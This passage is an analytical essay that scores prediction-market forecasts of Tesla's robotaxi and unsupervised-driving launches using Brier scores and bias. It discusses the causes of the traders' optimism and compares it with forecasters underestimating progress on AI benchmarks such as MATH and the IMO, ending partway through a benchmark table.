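The user brianwang argued for Yes, saying that hundreds of Cybercabs were already in the factory and that Tesla could remove its Californian safety drivers in about four months. ChristopherRandles asked how long the permit would take, since Tesla had not yet applied. Reeves put the chance well under 10% because each new version of the software would need months of testing. Events have favoured the sceptics, but brianwang rightly noted that counts based on public sightings could be far too low for Tesla's fleet, since they had identified only 67 of about 1,000 Waymos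 in the Bay Area.

Tesla's robotaxi rides alone could not produce a Yes, however much they were undercounted. If all 10 million of Tesla's "autonomous" miles were unsupervised, took place in 2026 and had a passenger aboard, they would amount to about 2.4 million rides at Waymo's average passenger trip of 4.25 miles. Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in California between July and September.

The only remaining way for the market to resolve Yes is through trips in owners' cars. Tesla requires owners to watch the road, but the second condition depends on what the human actually does, so a commute with an owner who looks at a phone throughout could count. Nobody publishes a count of such trips. The market should resolve No unless Grugett accepts them.

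The other wager is between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies' claims, and Nathan Young, a forecaster. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025) describes it as a bet on the progress of Waymo and Tesla robotaxis. The question opened on June 25, 2025, three days after the Austin launch, closes on December 31, 2026, and should settle by March 1, 2027. The first eight forecasters gave Marcus 65.6%, Young 26.5%, and some other result the rest. A later forecast from 58 people, listed beside Barnett's Las Vegas question, gave Marcus 89.7% and Young 8.2%.

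The exact terms, including which side each man took, are unconfirmed. Judging by the odds, Marcus appears to have bet that Tesla would stay behind. If the bet compares total rides or cities served, Tesla cannot plausibly catch up in the four weeks left. To win, Young would need a narrower measure, such as weekly miles in Austin.

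## How large the error was

Two figures measure how far a set of prices missed: the Brier score, and the average bias, which shows whether the misses lean one way. For N contracts, write p for a price as a fraction and o for the outcome, 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Average bias = mean price − share of contracts that paid Yes

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A positive bias means traders expected more events than happened. On contracts with deadlines, this means they expected events too early.

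### Three contracts that settled No

An Electrek article from June 30, 2025 gives prices for three Polymarket contracts. One price, 14%, was from about two weeks earlier, and the other two were from that day.

| Contract | Price | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless service by June 30 | 14% | 0 | 0.020 |
| Driverless service by July 31 | 21% | 0 | 0.044 |
| Unsupervised driving by December 31 | 59% | 0 | 0.348 |
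| Average | 31% | 0 | 0.137 |

None of the events happened in time, so the bias equals the mean price, 31 percentage points. The Brier score is 0.137, and the contract priced at 59% accounts for 85% of it.

Even perfectly calibrated prices would often produce a bias as large as 31 points on three contracts. If the outcomes were independent, all three would settle No 28% of the time (0.86 × 0.79 × 0.41). Good news for one Tesla contract was usually good news for the others, so the chance would be higher, up to a maximum of 41%, the chance of No on the unsupervised contract alone.

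The Brier score makes the error look even smaller. A forecaster who correctly puts the odds of an event at 59% still expects a score of 0.24 (0.59 × 0.41), because the event either happens or doesn't. Averaged over the three contracts, the expected score for perfectly calibrated prices is 0.176. The traders did better than that, at 0.137, even though every price was too high in hindsight. They scored well on the two contracts they priced low, so a respectable Brier score can hide a tendency to expect launches too early.

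### Adding a contract that paid Yes

All three of those contracts settled No, so their bias could not have been negative. A fairer sample would also include contracts that paid Yes. The contract on a driverless service by December 31, 2025 apparently did, after Tesla opened its app to the public in September. Struct shows only that contract's closing trades, at 99.9 cents, so its price on June 30 has to be assumed. It should have been at least 21%, the chance given for July, because a launch before August would also have met the December deadline. If the chance had stayed at 21% in every later month through December, the price would have been about 76%.

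| Assumed price of the Yes contract | Mean of all four prices | Share that paid Yes | Bias | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 28.8% | 25% | +3.8 points | 0.26 |
| 50% | 36.0% | 25% | +11.0 points | 0.17 |
| 76% | 42.5% | 25% | +17.5 points | 0.12 |

Adding one contract, which resolved Yes, cuts the bias from 31 points to somewhere between 4 and 18. The smallest bias occurs with the worst Brier score. If traders had priced the Yes contract at 21%, they would have been badly wrong about it, but their pessimism there would have cancelled much of their optimism elsewhere. A small bias therefore doesn't prove that the forecasts were good, and it should be reported with the Brier score.

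### Turning prices into dates

When a market lists several deadlines for one event, the gaps between the prices show how fast traders expected it to arrive. On January 12, 2026, Polymarket had unsupervised driving at 29% by March 31 and 44% by June 30. Those prices give the 21% chance of a second-quarter launch mentioned earlier:

Chance in the second quarter, given no launch by March = (0.44 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29) = 0.21

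Spread evenly over each period, those prices imply about a 12% chance of a launch per month until the end of March, then under 8% per month in the spring. A falling rate can be reasonable, because if Tesla missed March, traders would have learned something discouraging about its software and had reason to expect a longer wait.

The same arithmetic gives the date by which traders thought a launch was as likely as not. At just under 8% a month, the chance would have risen from 44% at the end of June to 50% in mid-August 2026. The higher prices in *Tesla Unsupervised FSD Launch Timeline Forecast*, 53% and 71%, put that date in late March, so traders had made it almost five months earlier within days of the first rides without monitors. The lower January prices implied a date about two months after the June expansion across metropolitan Austin, and the higher ones implied a date about three months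 before it.

Applying the method to the prices from June 30, 2025 separates two beliefs that the 31-point bias combines. Traders gave a public "driverless" service a 21% chance per month, which puts the even-odds date, when the cumulative chance reaches 50%, in late September. Tesla opened the service on September 3, so traders were more than three weeks too pessimistic. They gave unsupervised driving a 59% chance by the end of December, which puts its even-odds date at about November 20. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) dates the first such rides to January 22, and Tesla's head of AI wrote that only "a few" cars were involved. Traders were two months early if those few cars count, and about seven months early if the event is the expansion in June.

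These dates are rough because they assume that a launch was equally likely on every remaining day, but they express the error in months, which is probably closer to what most people mean by "too optimistic". Even a seven-month error was not very unlikely by the traders' own estimate, since the rate behind the 59% price implied about an 18% chance that the wait would last until the following June.

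### Many deadlines, one event

More contracts would not necessarily provide more evidence. Struct lists six Polymarket contracts on the "driverless" service, with deadlines from June 2025 to June 2026, and three on unsupervised driving in 2025. Going by the final trades and the dates of events, six of the nine settled No and three Yes. But all six "driverless" results follow from the opening on September 3, and all three unsupervised results from Tesla keeping its monitors through December.

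The bias can even change sign depending on which deadlines an exchange lists. For example, a trader on June 30, 2025 might think there is a steady 21% chance each month that Tesla opens the service, and price five deadlines accordingly.

| Deadline | Price at 21% a month | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 31, 2025 | 21% | No |
| August 31, 2025 | 38% | No |
| October 31, 2025 | 61% | Yes |
| December 31, 2025 | 76% | Yes |
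| June 30, 2026 | 94% | Yes |

The trader's bias is +29 points on the July and August contracts, which looks like hype, and −23 points on the three later contracts, which looks like scepticism. Over all five contracts, it is −2 points. The trader held one belief throughout, and it was wrong by less than a month. Most of the apparent optimism here comes from short deadlines, so a list of expired monthly contracts is better evidence of how often the exchange reopened the question than of how wrong anyone was.

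### When to read the price, and how much each market counts

The choice of day matters nearly as much. The June contract fell from 14% to 2% in about two weeks, which cut its squared error from 0.020 to 0.0004. Prices can also differ within a day. On June 30 Hetzner put the odds of a July launch at "less than one in three", while Electrek gave 21%. A price of 32% would have given a squared error of 0.10, more than twice the 0.044 in the first table. Using closing prices for all three figures would shrink the bias from 31 points to about a tenth of a point, since, according to Struct, even the unsupervised contract closed at 99.8 to 99.9 cents for No.

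The three prices in the worked example also had different lead times. Traders had two weeks left on the June contract, a month on the July one and six months on the unsupervised one. The 59% looks so bad partly because nobody had yet seen how little would change in Austin over the summer. Molla reported that after Tesla's October earnings call, the price fell to its lowest point since the contract opened. A study that took each price ten weeks before the contract's deadline would therefore have found a smaller error.

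A simple average gives a contract with 174 traders and $182,000 in volume on Struct the same weight as the June contract, which had 3,832 traders and $18 million in volume. Weighting the three No contracts by volume lowers their mean price from 31% to 17%, because the June contract, priced at 14%, accounts for most of the volume. Weighting them by number of traders gives 29%.

Volume is a poor basis for weighting the contracts, though. Less than $500,000 had changed hands on the June contract when it stood at 14%, so nearly all of its weight comes from later bets at other prices. According to Struct, 1,081 traders exchanged $12 million on the contract for a driverless service by October 31, while twice as many people traded about a twelfth as much on the unsupervised contract. A simple average is less misleading here, provided that nobody takes it for the opinion of a large crowd.

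### Markets with no result

The calculation excludes cancelled markets. Manifold's *Will Tesla launch unsupervised full self driving as a paid service* concerned a launch in Austin in June 2025. Its creator, GordanKnott, resolved it N/A on April 29, two months before the deadline. GordanKnott had thought the meaning of "unsupervised" was clear, but traders disagreed over whether even Waymo would qualify. One trader, TiredCliche, argued that a taxi driver who kept asking the passenger for help would not be driving alone, and that Waymo's cars similarly relied on help from remote staff. GordanKnott concluded that either answer would now favour one reading over the other.

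Reeves objected that cancelling a market because traders complain can be unfair. He expected the ambiguities not to matter, since Tesla would most likely either miss the date or launch something resembling Waymo. Tesla instead launched with an employee in the passenger seat, but GordanKnott's rules already covered that case. Under an April 10 clarification, any supervisor seen in the cars counted as required, and the original terms excluded limited beta programmes, so the market would almost certainly have settled No.

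The missing price could have shifted the bias either way. A price of 50% would have raised the bias of the three No contracts from 31 points to 36, and a price of 10% would have lowered it to 26.

The other cancelled market, Bayesian's *When will Tesla launch unsupervised full self driving?*, had eleven monthly deadlines, from the end of August 2025 to the end of June 2026. Its wording was almost the same as Polymarket's. Traders asked what "broadly accessible" meant and whether a service confined to one area would count. One suggested defining remote supervision by what a rider could observe, arguing that Tesla would keep its mix of software and staff secret. Bayesian did not want to do the work of settling these questions, offered to cover the cost if somebody else made a clearer version, and resolved every deadline N/A on August 31.

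The size of the bias would have depended on how the disputed phrase was read. The five deadlines up to the end of 2025 would have settled No under any reading. If the few cars of January 22 made the service broadly accessible, the other six would have settled Yes, or 55% of the total. If it took the June expansion to do that, only the last would have settled Yes, or 9%. Whatever the prices were, the bias would have differed by 45 points between the two readings.

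Cancelled markets are unlikely to be a random sample, because traders who expect to lose have a strong incentive to ask for a cancellation. BlueDragon, who ran a Manifold market on the same June launch, refused to cancel the market, settled it No and then complained of bad reviews from "sour grapers". The two creators faced similar arguments about similar questions, but only BlueDragon's market has an outcome that can be counted.

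Neglected markets have the same effect. Manifold's *Tesla launches unsupervised FSD service in Austin by December 31, 2025* gave December as the deadline in its title and July in its rules, and it was still open at 10% after both dates had passed. The right answer seems to be No for either deadline. A trader linked to a December 21 report of paid rides without monitors, but Sherwood News' *Tesla has two days to remove Robotaxi safety drivers in Austin* reported that monitors were still in the cars at the end of the month.

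### The contracts that can be scored

The table below lists Tesla contracts with known outcomes. Manifold outcomes are the settlements the site displays. Polymarket outcomes are inferred from final trades within a fraction of a cent of 0 or 100 cents and from dated press reports of what Tesla had done. Delays are measured from each contract's deadline.

| Contract | Price and date | Outcome | When the event came |
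|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: driverless service by June 30, 2025 | 14%, mid-June 2025 | No | 9 weeks late |
| Polymarket: driverless service by July 31, 2025 | 21%, June 30, 2025 | No | 5 weeks late |
| Polymarket: unsupervised driving by December 31, 2025 | 59%, June 30, 2025 | No | 3 weeks late for the first rides, 5 to 6 months for all of metropolitan Austin |
| Manifold: 10,000 driverless rides in 2025 | 45%, August 2025 | No | probably less than 6 months late |
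| Polymarket: driverless service by December 31, 2025 | no early price | Yes | 4 months before the deadline |

The last delay among the No contracts is an estimate. Tesla's mileage figures suggest that its unsupervised cars had driven roughly 250,000 miles by the end of June 2026, enough for well over 10,000 rides of typical Waymo length.

Over the four contracts with early prices, the bias is 35 points and the Brier score is 0.15. But the table covers only two events, the opening of the app to the public in September 2025 and the removal of the monitors, which began in January 2026. Even those two are related, since both depended on one company's progress. It would take about 45 independent contracts priced near 50% to distinguish a true bias of 15 points from bad luck with reasonable confidence.

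The selection of prices that were reported also skews the sample. Electrek and Hetzner reported odds at the end of June 2025 because people were losing money on a missed deadline. Nobody had the same reason to report the early price of a contract that would pay Yes in September. The Manifold market on Tesla's first robotaxi fare, which settled Yes in January 2026, also lacks a reported early price. All four early prices in the table therefore come from contracts that settled No, so 35 points is more likely to overstate the bias than to understate it.

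The thirteen Waymo areas that Manifold traders priced by November 2024 offer a partial check, because some settled Yes and others No. The mean price was 29%, but only two areas (15%) settled Yes, so prices were 14 points too high on average. This estimate is not much firmer, because there were only five traders and Waymo's expansion plans link the areas.

One missing settlement could change the Tesla figure more than any refinement of the method. Kalshi's contract on a public release of the robotaxi by the end of 2025 stood at about 77% in late May. Adding it to the four priced contracts would make the bias 43 points if Kalshi settled it No, or 23 points if Kalshi accepted the September opening and settled it Yes.

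## Why prices ran ahead of events

On June 30, 2025, traders gave Tesla a 21% chance of opening a driverless taxi service by the end of July. Tesla missed that deadline by about five weeks, so the low price looks reasonable. On the same day, traders gave unsupervised driving a 59% chance by December, which was too early. Part of the difference comes from loose wording in the taxi contract, which allowed an employee in the passenger seat. General enthusiasm for Tesla does not explain the difference well, because it would have pushed up both prices.

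### Musk's dates and Musk's fans

Traders may have anchored on Musk's dates, starting from them and adjusting too little. They certainly listened to him. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Sees 'Money-Making Opportunity'* (2025) reported that Yes on the June taxi contract jumped from 14% to 45% after he recommended it. Ten days later it was at 2%. Using the 45% price in the error calculation would have raised the contract's squared error from 0.02 to 0.20.

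Traders had some reason to bid the price up on Musk's hint ten days before the deadline, since he decides when Tesla opens a service. Those buyers may have been right about the launch but missed the clause that excluded invited riders.

Musk's record suggests a more sensible starting point for forecasts than the dates he announces. The journalists Kirsten Grind, Jack Ewing and two colleagues reviewed 602 goals he had set for his companies over 15 years. According to a summary in the comments on *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (DSHR's Blog, 2026), he did what he said he would about 19% of the time and was late or failed about 35% of the time. Most of the other goals were too vague to judge or not yet due. He met about one in three of the goals that had a clear result.

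A trader who knew nothing else might have priced any Musk deadline at around 35%. The market priced the June taxi service well below that and unsupervised driving in 2025 well above it. Musk had promised both, so anchoring on his promises fits only the second price.

By 2026 traders seemed more skeptical. In May, Musk said driverless Teslas would be widespread in the United States by the end of the year. JBizNews' *Musk Predicts Widespread Robotaxis by Year-End. Prediction Markets Say Otherwise* contrasted his forecast with traders' odds of about 13% for a California launch by June 30. The contrast is weaker than the headline suggests, because those odds covered a single state and a deadline six months earlier. The article also described traders as sharply divided over unsupervised driving by June 30.

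Tesla also has unusually loyal small shareholders, and some of them may bet on what they hope for. In June, Fortune (2025) quoted the market strategist Matt Maley as saying that such investors had done very well by buying after bad news about Musk. On Polymarket, the same habit would mean buying Yes whenever the price fell. Besides the trader who lost on the June contract and immediately bet on July, Electrek found one person who had lost $50,000 by following Musk's tip.

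But nobody has matched Polymarket accounts with shareholdings, and shareholders could also buy No as insurance, because it would pay out when a missed launch hurt the share price. Loyal buyers also can't hold a price up if enough people are willing to sell to them, as many were in late June 2025.

Another price fell almost as fast that summer. Hetzner (2025), in *‘Elon is gambling’*, reported on July 20 that Polymarket's odds of a fully functioning robotaxi service by the end of the year had dropped to 42%, from a high of 86% a month earlier. His description best fits the "driverless" contract. That contract apparently resolved Yes in September, in which case 42% was too low and disappointed traders had overcorrected. If he meant the "unsupervised" contract, 42% was still too high. Either way, traders halved their odds in a month, so they were not still relying on the company's promises.

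### A lean towards Yes

Kalshi traders tend to overpay for Yes in markets about a particular company or person. Bartlett and O’Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million trades in 478,167 Kalshi markets and found that Yes cost too much at every price level in markets of this kind. Contracts priced at 40 to 49 cents paid out only 37% of the time, and the average market traded 4.5 percentage points above the rate at which such markets settled Yes. The average gap was 0.2 points in markets about broad quantities such as inflation or share indices.

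A robotaxi contract belongs in the first group, so this lean probably explains some of the error, but it can't explain most of it. The widest gap Bartlett and O'Hara found at any price level was 8.6 points, and subtracting that from 59% still leaves about 50%.

The lean toward Yes is also easy to exaggerate. Edelstein (2026), summarising the same research in *Study’s Finding*, notes that traders in these markets buy Yes about 61% of the time, while Yes wins about 32% of the time. By itself, that comparison doesn't show whether Yes was overpriced. A Yes share that wins 32% of the time is fairly priced at 32 cents, regardless of how many people want to buy it.

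The artist Sterling Crispin built a bot that buys only No on Polymarket, where about 73% of markets settle No. The bot loses money, according to Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket*. One bot is a small experiment, but buyers should expect no profit if No wins 73% of the time and costs 73 cents on average.

Overpriced long shots are a separate problem, because a long shot can be either a Yes or a No share. In Bürgi and colleagues' data on 46,282 Kalshi contracts, buyers who paid 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents earned a little. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, got a much less certain result from 588 million Polymarket trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19% of the money spent on them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. When they grouped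 related markets and counted each group once, the loss became a 4% gain. In the technology category, long shots lost an average of 21% per market.

Whatever the true size of this bias, it doesn't explain why the most important contract, on unsupervised driving, was priced too high. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that purchases at around 60 cents did best and those at 20 to 25 cents did worst. If that pattern held here, 21 cents for a July launch was slightly overpriced and 59 cents for unsupervised driving was slightly underpriced.

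None of these results separates whether an event happens from when it happens. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) does this for Polymarket questions about geopolitical conflicts, using 1,551 contracts on 338 questions. Many of these questions had several deadlines, so the paper could compare prices across them, as with the Tesla contracts in the previous section. It found that only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned the date.

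The American strike on Iran on February 28, 2026 shows how little traders can know about timing. Within six weeks, they first expected the strike too early and then too late. A contract on a strike by January 31 reached 78% and settled No. The day before the strike, the contract for February 28 stood at 7%.

Traders in Tesla contracts may likewise have been fairly sure that driverless Teslas would come but much less sure when. But the study doesn't show that traders generally expect events too soon. For 42 of the 50 events whose dates could be compared, prices one day before the event implied a date that was too late, by a median of 18 days. This is weak evidence of caution, because all the deadlines still open at that point are in the future, so the implied date can hardly be too early. There were also false alarms. Of 180 contracts that expired in the 90 days before an event, 35 had closed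 at 50% or higher on at least one day.

Conflicts also differ from product launches, for which executives may announce dates on earnings calls. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) analyzed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that pooling different subjects can hide large differences in accuracy. A bias in Kalshi's company markets may therefore not be the same size in Polymarket's robotaxi markets. Investment Officer describes a growing body of research showing that prices on platforms like Polymarket often resemble serious forecasts, which is another reason not to blame a 35-point error on a general fault in the traders.

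### Money tied up until the deadline

The Yes price of an unlikely event can stay too high because a No buyer's money is locked up until the deadline. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within a year and a savings account pays 4%. A No share will be worth 99 cents on average at the deadline, so it beats the savings account only if it costs less than 95.2 cents today (0.99 / 1.04). Traders would therefore have no reason to correct a Yes price of nearly 5%.

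The same calculation gives the highest price that interest alone could sustain for other events:

| True chance of Yes | Six months to the deadline | One year to the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 21.6% | 23.1% |
| 40% | 41.2% | 42.3% |

Traders' cash is tied up until a market settles, which can multiply the apparent chance of an unlikely event almost fivefold. The same effect adds one to three percentage points when the event has a real chance of happening.

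On June 30, 2025, a No share in the market on Tesla's unsupervised driving cost 41 cents. Six months later it paid a dollar, a return of 144%. Traders couldn't have counted on that return, but one who put Tesla's chances at 40% would have expected to get back 60 cents for every 41 cents spent, a return of 46% in six months. Interest on savings was too low to explain why such a trader would stay out of the market.

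Interest doesn't fully explain why cheap contracts were overpriced either. According to Bürgi and colleagues, Page and Clemen used it to explain the overpricing of long shots on InTrade, an older exchange where the bias disappeared as contracts neared their close. But the prices Bürgi and colleagues studied all come from the last ten days before closing, when interest at 4% a year amounts to about a tenth of a cent per dollar, and buyers of long shots still lost heavily. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found that losses were no smaller where Polymarket lets traders share collateral across related markets, which reduces the cash they must lock up.

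Risk is a better reason for leaving a high price alone. Bartlett and O'Hara calculated that a trader who sold Yes to every eager buyer in Kalshi's company and personal markets would have earned $9.91 million. That is more than twice what traders made by taking both sides, but the results varied over three times as much from market to market. The worst losses all came in markets that settled Yes, where some of the buyers knew the outcome in advance.

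This danger was acute for anyone who bet against Tesla. Tesla could make the "driverless" contract resolve Yes just by opening an app, and in September it did. Removing the supervisors was harder, but Tesla would still know about it before traders did.

That might persuade a sceptic to bet less, but the unsupervised contract drew only about $1 million over its whole life, so a few sceptics with modest stakes could have moved the price a long way. They didn't, which suggests that many of the people watching thought the probability was close to 59%.

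### Failures too rare to notice

Traders may have overestimated driverless cars because a car can drive very well and still be far from ready to drive without a human. A critical disengagement occurs when the human takes over from the software to prevent something serious. Hetzner reported that in July 2025 the FSD Community Tracker showed one about every 340 miles. He said the average American driver goes 700,000 miles per accident.

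The table converts those two figures into numbers of trips and fleet sizes, using Waymo's average passenger trip of 4.25 miles and an assumed 200 miles a day per taxi, a figure quoted on DSHR's Blog.

| | One failure per 340 miles | One failure per 700,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between failures | 80 | about 165,000 |
| Trips with no failure | 98.75% | 99.9994% |
| Failures in a fleet of 10 cars | about 6 a day | about 1 a year |
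| Failures in a fleet of 1,000 cars | almost 590 a day | 1 every three or four days |

Passengers would find it hard to tell a car that completes 98.75% of rides without a serious failure from one that completes 99.9994%. Someone who took twenty rides in the worse car would have a 78% chance of seeing no serious failure. But that car fails about 2,000 times as often, so its software would have to halve its failure rate eleven times to match the better one. Joe Tegtmeyer, a Tesla enthusiast, called his first 42-minute ride "almost perfect", even though an employee had to stop the car at a railway crossing.

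The 340-mile figure is poor data, however. The Tesla owners who supply it are not a random sample of drivers, and they compete for weekly recognition as top contributors. They were also testing the software version in customers' cars, while the robotaxis probably ran a newer one. Elias Martinez, who hosts the tracker, thought the two versions were close because both made similar mistakes, such as driving in the wrong lane.

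The biggest weakness is that a disengagement does not always prevent a crash. A nervous driver may take over when the car would have coped, and nobody can tell afterwards. Even if only one in a hundred critical disengagements would have ended in a crash, the software would have crashed every 34,000 miles, about twenty times as often as Hetzner's average driver.

Tesla's crash reports give a rough check. By mid-January 2026 the company had reported 14 crashes in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, according to Lambert's figures, reproduced on DSHR's Blog. Some may have been minor bumps that human drivers would never report, which would exaggerate the robotaxis' crash rate relative to theirs. But the cars also had employees aboard to prevent crashes, so the rate makes the software look safer than it was. Together with the tracker, these figures suggest that Tesla's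 software in 2025 was between ten and 2,000 times worse than an average driver. Even the low end of that range was hard to reconcile with a 59% chance of removing the supervisors within six months.

A small fleet can run on much less reliable software than a large one. At one crash every 57,000 miles, two taxis would go nearly five months between crashes, while a fleet of 45 would have one about every six days. Tesla could therefore remove the monitors from a couple of cars in January, long before it could sensibly remove them from the whole fleet. Traders who expected a token launch in 2025 had a plausible view, and the launch came three weeks after the year ended.

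The tracker gave traders good reason to sell Yes in June 2025, but anyone still relying on it a year later would have been far too pessimistic. Later figures quoted on DSHR's Blog, from 344,000 miles with version 14 of the software, put critical disengagements at one every 1,996 miles overall and one every 869 miles in cities. The overall figure had improved nearly sixfold in roughly a year. At that pace, the software would not have reached 700,000 miles between critical disengagements until about 2029, but Tesla had more than 200 unsupervised cars on the road by September 2026.

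### Waiting for permission

Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, blames a different misjudgment. In *Automated Driving on Polymarket* (April 2026), he argued that many traders in Tesla markets were "systematically pricing technology risk" when they should have been pricing "regulatory risk". In his view, they considered whether the software would be good enough but not whether regulators would let Tesla use it, and so consistently overestimated what Tesla would deliver in the near term.

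His first example was the contract on a driverless Tesla service launching in California by June 30, then priced at 17%. A launch needed both working software and a permit, so its probability was the product of the two chances. A trader who agreed with the price and gave the software a 50% chance of being ready must have given the permit about a 34% chance. That was far too high, because less than three months remained and the required testing had not been done.

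Miller was right about California. In February, Tesla had told the state's regulator that its service there used supervised software and needed a licensed human driver, according to DSHR's Blog. Tesla argued that its cars should stay outside the state's rules for autonomous vehicles, so it was not about to receive a driverless permit.

Texas is the better test of whether permission explains the larger error, because permission was much easier to get there. Waymo was already carrying passengers in Austin without drivers when Tesla launched, so the state was clearly willing to allow it. If regulators had been Tesla's main obstacle, it should have put large numbers of driverless cars on Texas roads while it waited for California. Instead, almost a year after the launch, Tesla had 59 robotaxis nationwide, all in Texas, according to a report by Kara Carlson quoted on DSHR's Blog. Waymo had more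 than 600 in the same state.

The contract at 59% did not require a launch in California. A service open to the public in Texas could have settled it as Yes, and there Tesla was waiting for its own software. In fairness to Miller, he was writing about the markets open in April 2026, not those of the previous summer. Easy rules also leave the safety decision to the company, which has to answer for whatever its cars do, and Musk had said that Tesla would stop supervising each car when it felt that was safe.

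## Driverless cars too early, language-model benchmarks too late

Traders were too early in expecting Tesla to remove its supervisors, but people forecasting language models often expected progress too late. Most of their questions concerned benchmarks, fixed sets of test problems on which anyone can compare models' scores. Many of these forecasts come from paid contests and surveys rather than markets, but they have clear dates and numerical results.

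### School mathematics and exam questions

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters had to predict the best score any system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems created by Steinhardt's group, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first year's results.

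| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2, on recognising actions in video | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, on labelling images altered to cause mistakes | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters expected the MATH score to pass 50% in 2025, about three years later than it did. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast was bold. By comparison, traders were between two and seven months too early about unsupervised Teslas, although they were looking only six months ahead.

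The MATH result also depended on luck with the deadline. The model that scored 50.3% came out on June 30, the day the question resolved. If the question had resolved a day earlier, when the record was about 7%, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may have kept some of them from allowing for a surprise. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety put a score of 50.3% at around the 75th percentile for 2026, four years later.

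Progress was slower than forecast on only one benchmark, adversarial CIFAR-10, which is also the most similar to driving. It tests whether a system still works when someone has chosen the inputs to make it fail. This is only one result, but it suggests that forecasters could underrate average performance and overrate reliability in the same contest.

Some forecasters corrected themselves within a year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published predictions for the following June, which he later graded in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH score reached 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, while the MMLU score was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. Metaculus forecasters had expected a little more progress than he did, and he judged them slightly more accurate overall. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5%. Steinhardt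 estimated that combining two existing advances would already have given 74.2%.

### A gold medal in mathematics

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record on general questions). It asked them when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

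The squared errors are 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, compared with 0.35 for the 59% price on unsupervised Teslas. Forecasters also gave low odds to the scores that models reached on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test. Across the four outcomes, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. All four followed from the same improvement in language models, so, like the Tesla deadlines, they are not independent surprises.

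Knowing the field didn't guarantee a better forecast. Alexander Wei, the OpenAI researcher whose announcement appears in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, had studied under Steinhardt. In 2021 he predicted a score of 30% on MATH by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Two prominent writers on AI risk also disagreed in February 2022 about the chance of olympiad gold by 2025. Paul Christiano put it below 8% and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it above 16%, according to Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

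Traders had become much more hopeful by the approach of the 2025 contest. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* traded at 65% at one point in 2024 but had fallen to 44% shortly before the contest. That price was reasonable, because a slightly harder exam could have meant no gold medal that year. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved.

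Polymarket traders who were right about AI's mathematical ability could still lose money, because the 2025 contract paid Yes only if one of two named competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, showed that an AI had won. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* lists late trades at 0.1 cents for Yes, so the contract almost certainly settled No. Yudkowsky anticipated this problem in 2022, when he complained that the Grand Challenge required developers to release their system publicly before the contest, a condition that OpenAI's unreleased experimental model did not meet.

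The Metaculus user qumeric (2022) asked a similar question about the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, in *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*. The community predicted November 28, 2025, but Metaculus dates the event to February 3, 2025, almost ten months earlier.

### Forecasters who expected too much

By 2025 the errors were no longer all in the same direction. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, written to be very hard for AI. In spring 2025, when the best models scored below 20%, traders in Manifold's market *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025* expected a top score of 53.8% by the end of the year and put the chance of passing 50% at 55%.

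On February 2, 2026, a month after the deadline, the highest score was only 38.3%, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026). That figure comes from the Center for AI Safety, but the market relied mainly on Scale AI's leaderboard, so the official result may differ slightly. A 55% forecast for something that doesn't happen has a squared error of 0.30, close to the error on unsupervised Teslas.

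The pattern appeared in more than one market. In mid-2025, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* gave only a 13% chance to a score between 30% and 40%, and a 79% chance to a higher score. In the earlier market, the implied probability of passing 50% eventually fell to 11%.

AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, asked 421 people to forecast results on five other benchmarks for the end of 2025. The table shows their median forecasts, as reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, alongside the Manifold forecast.

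| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
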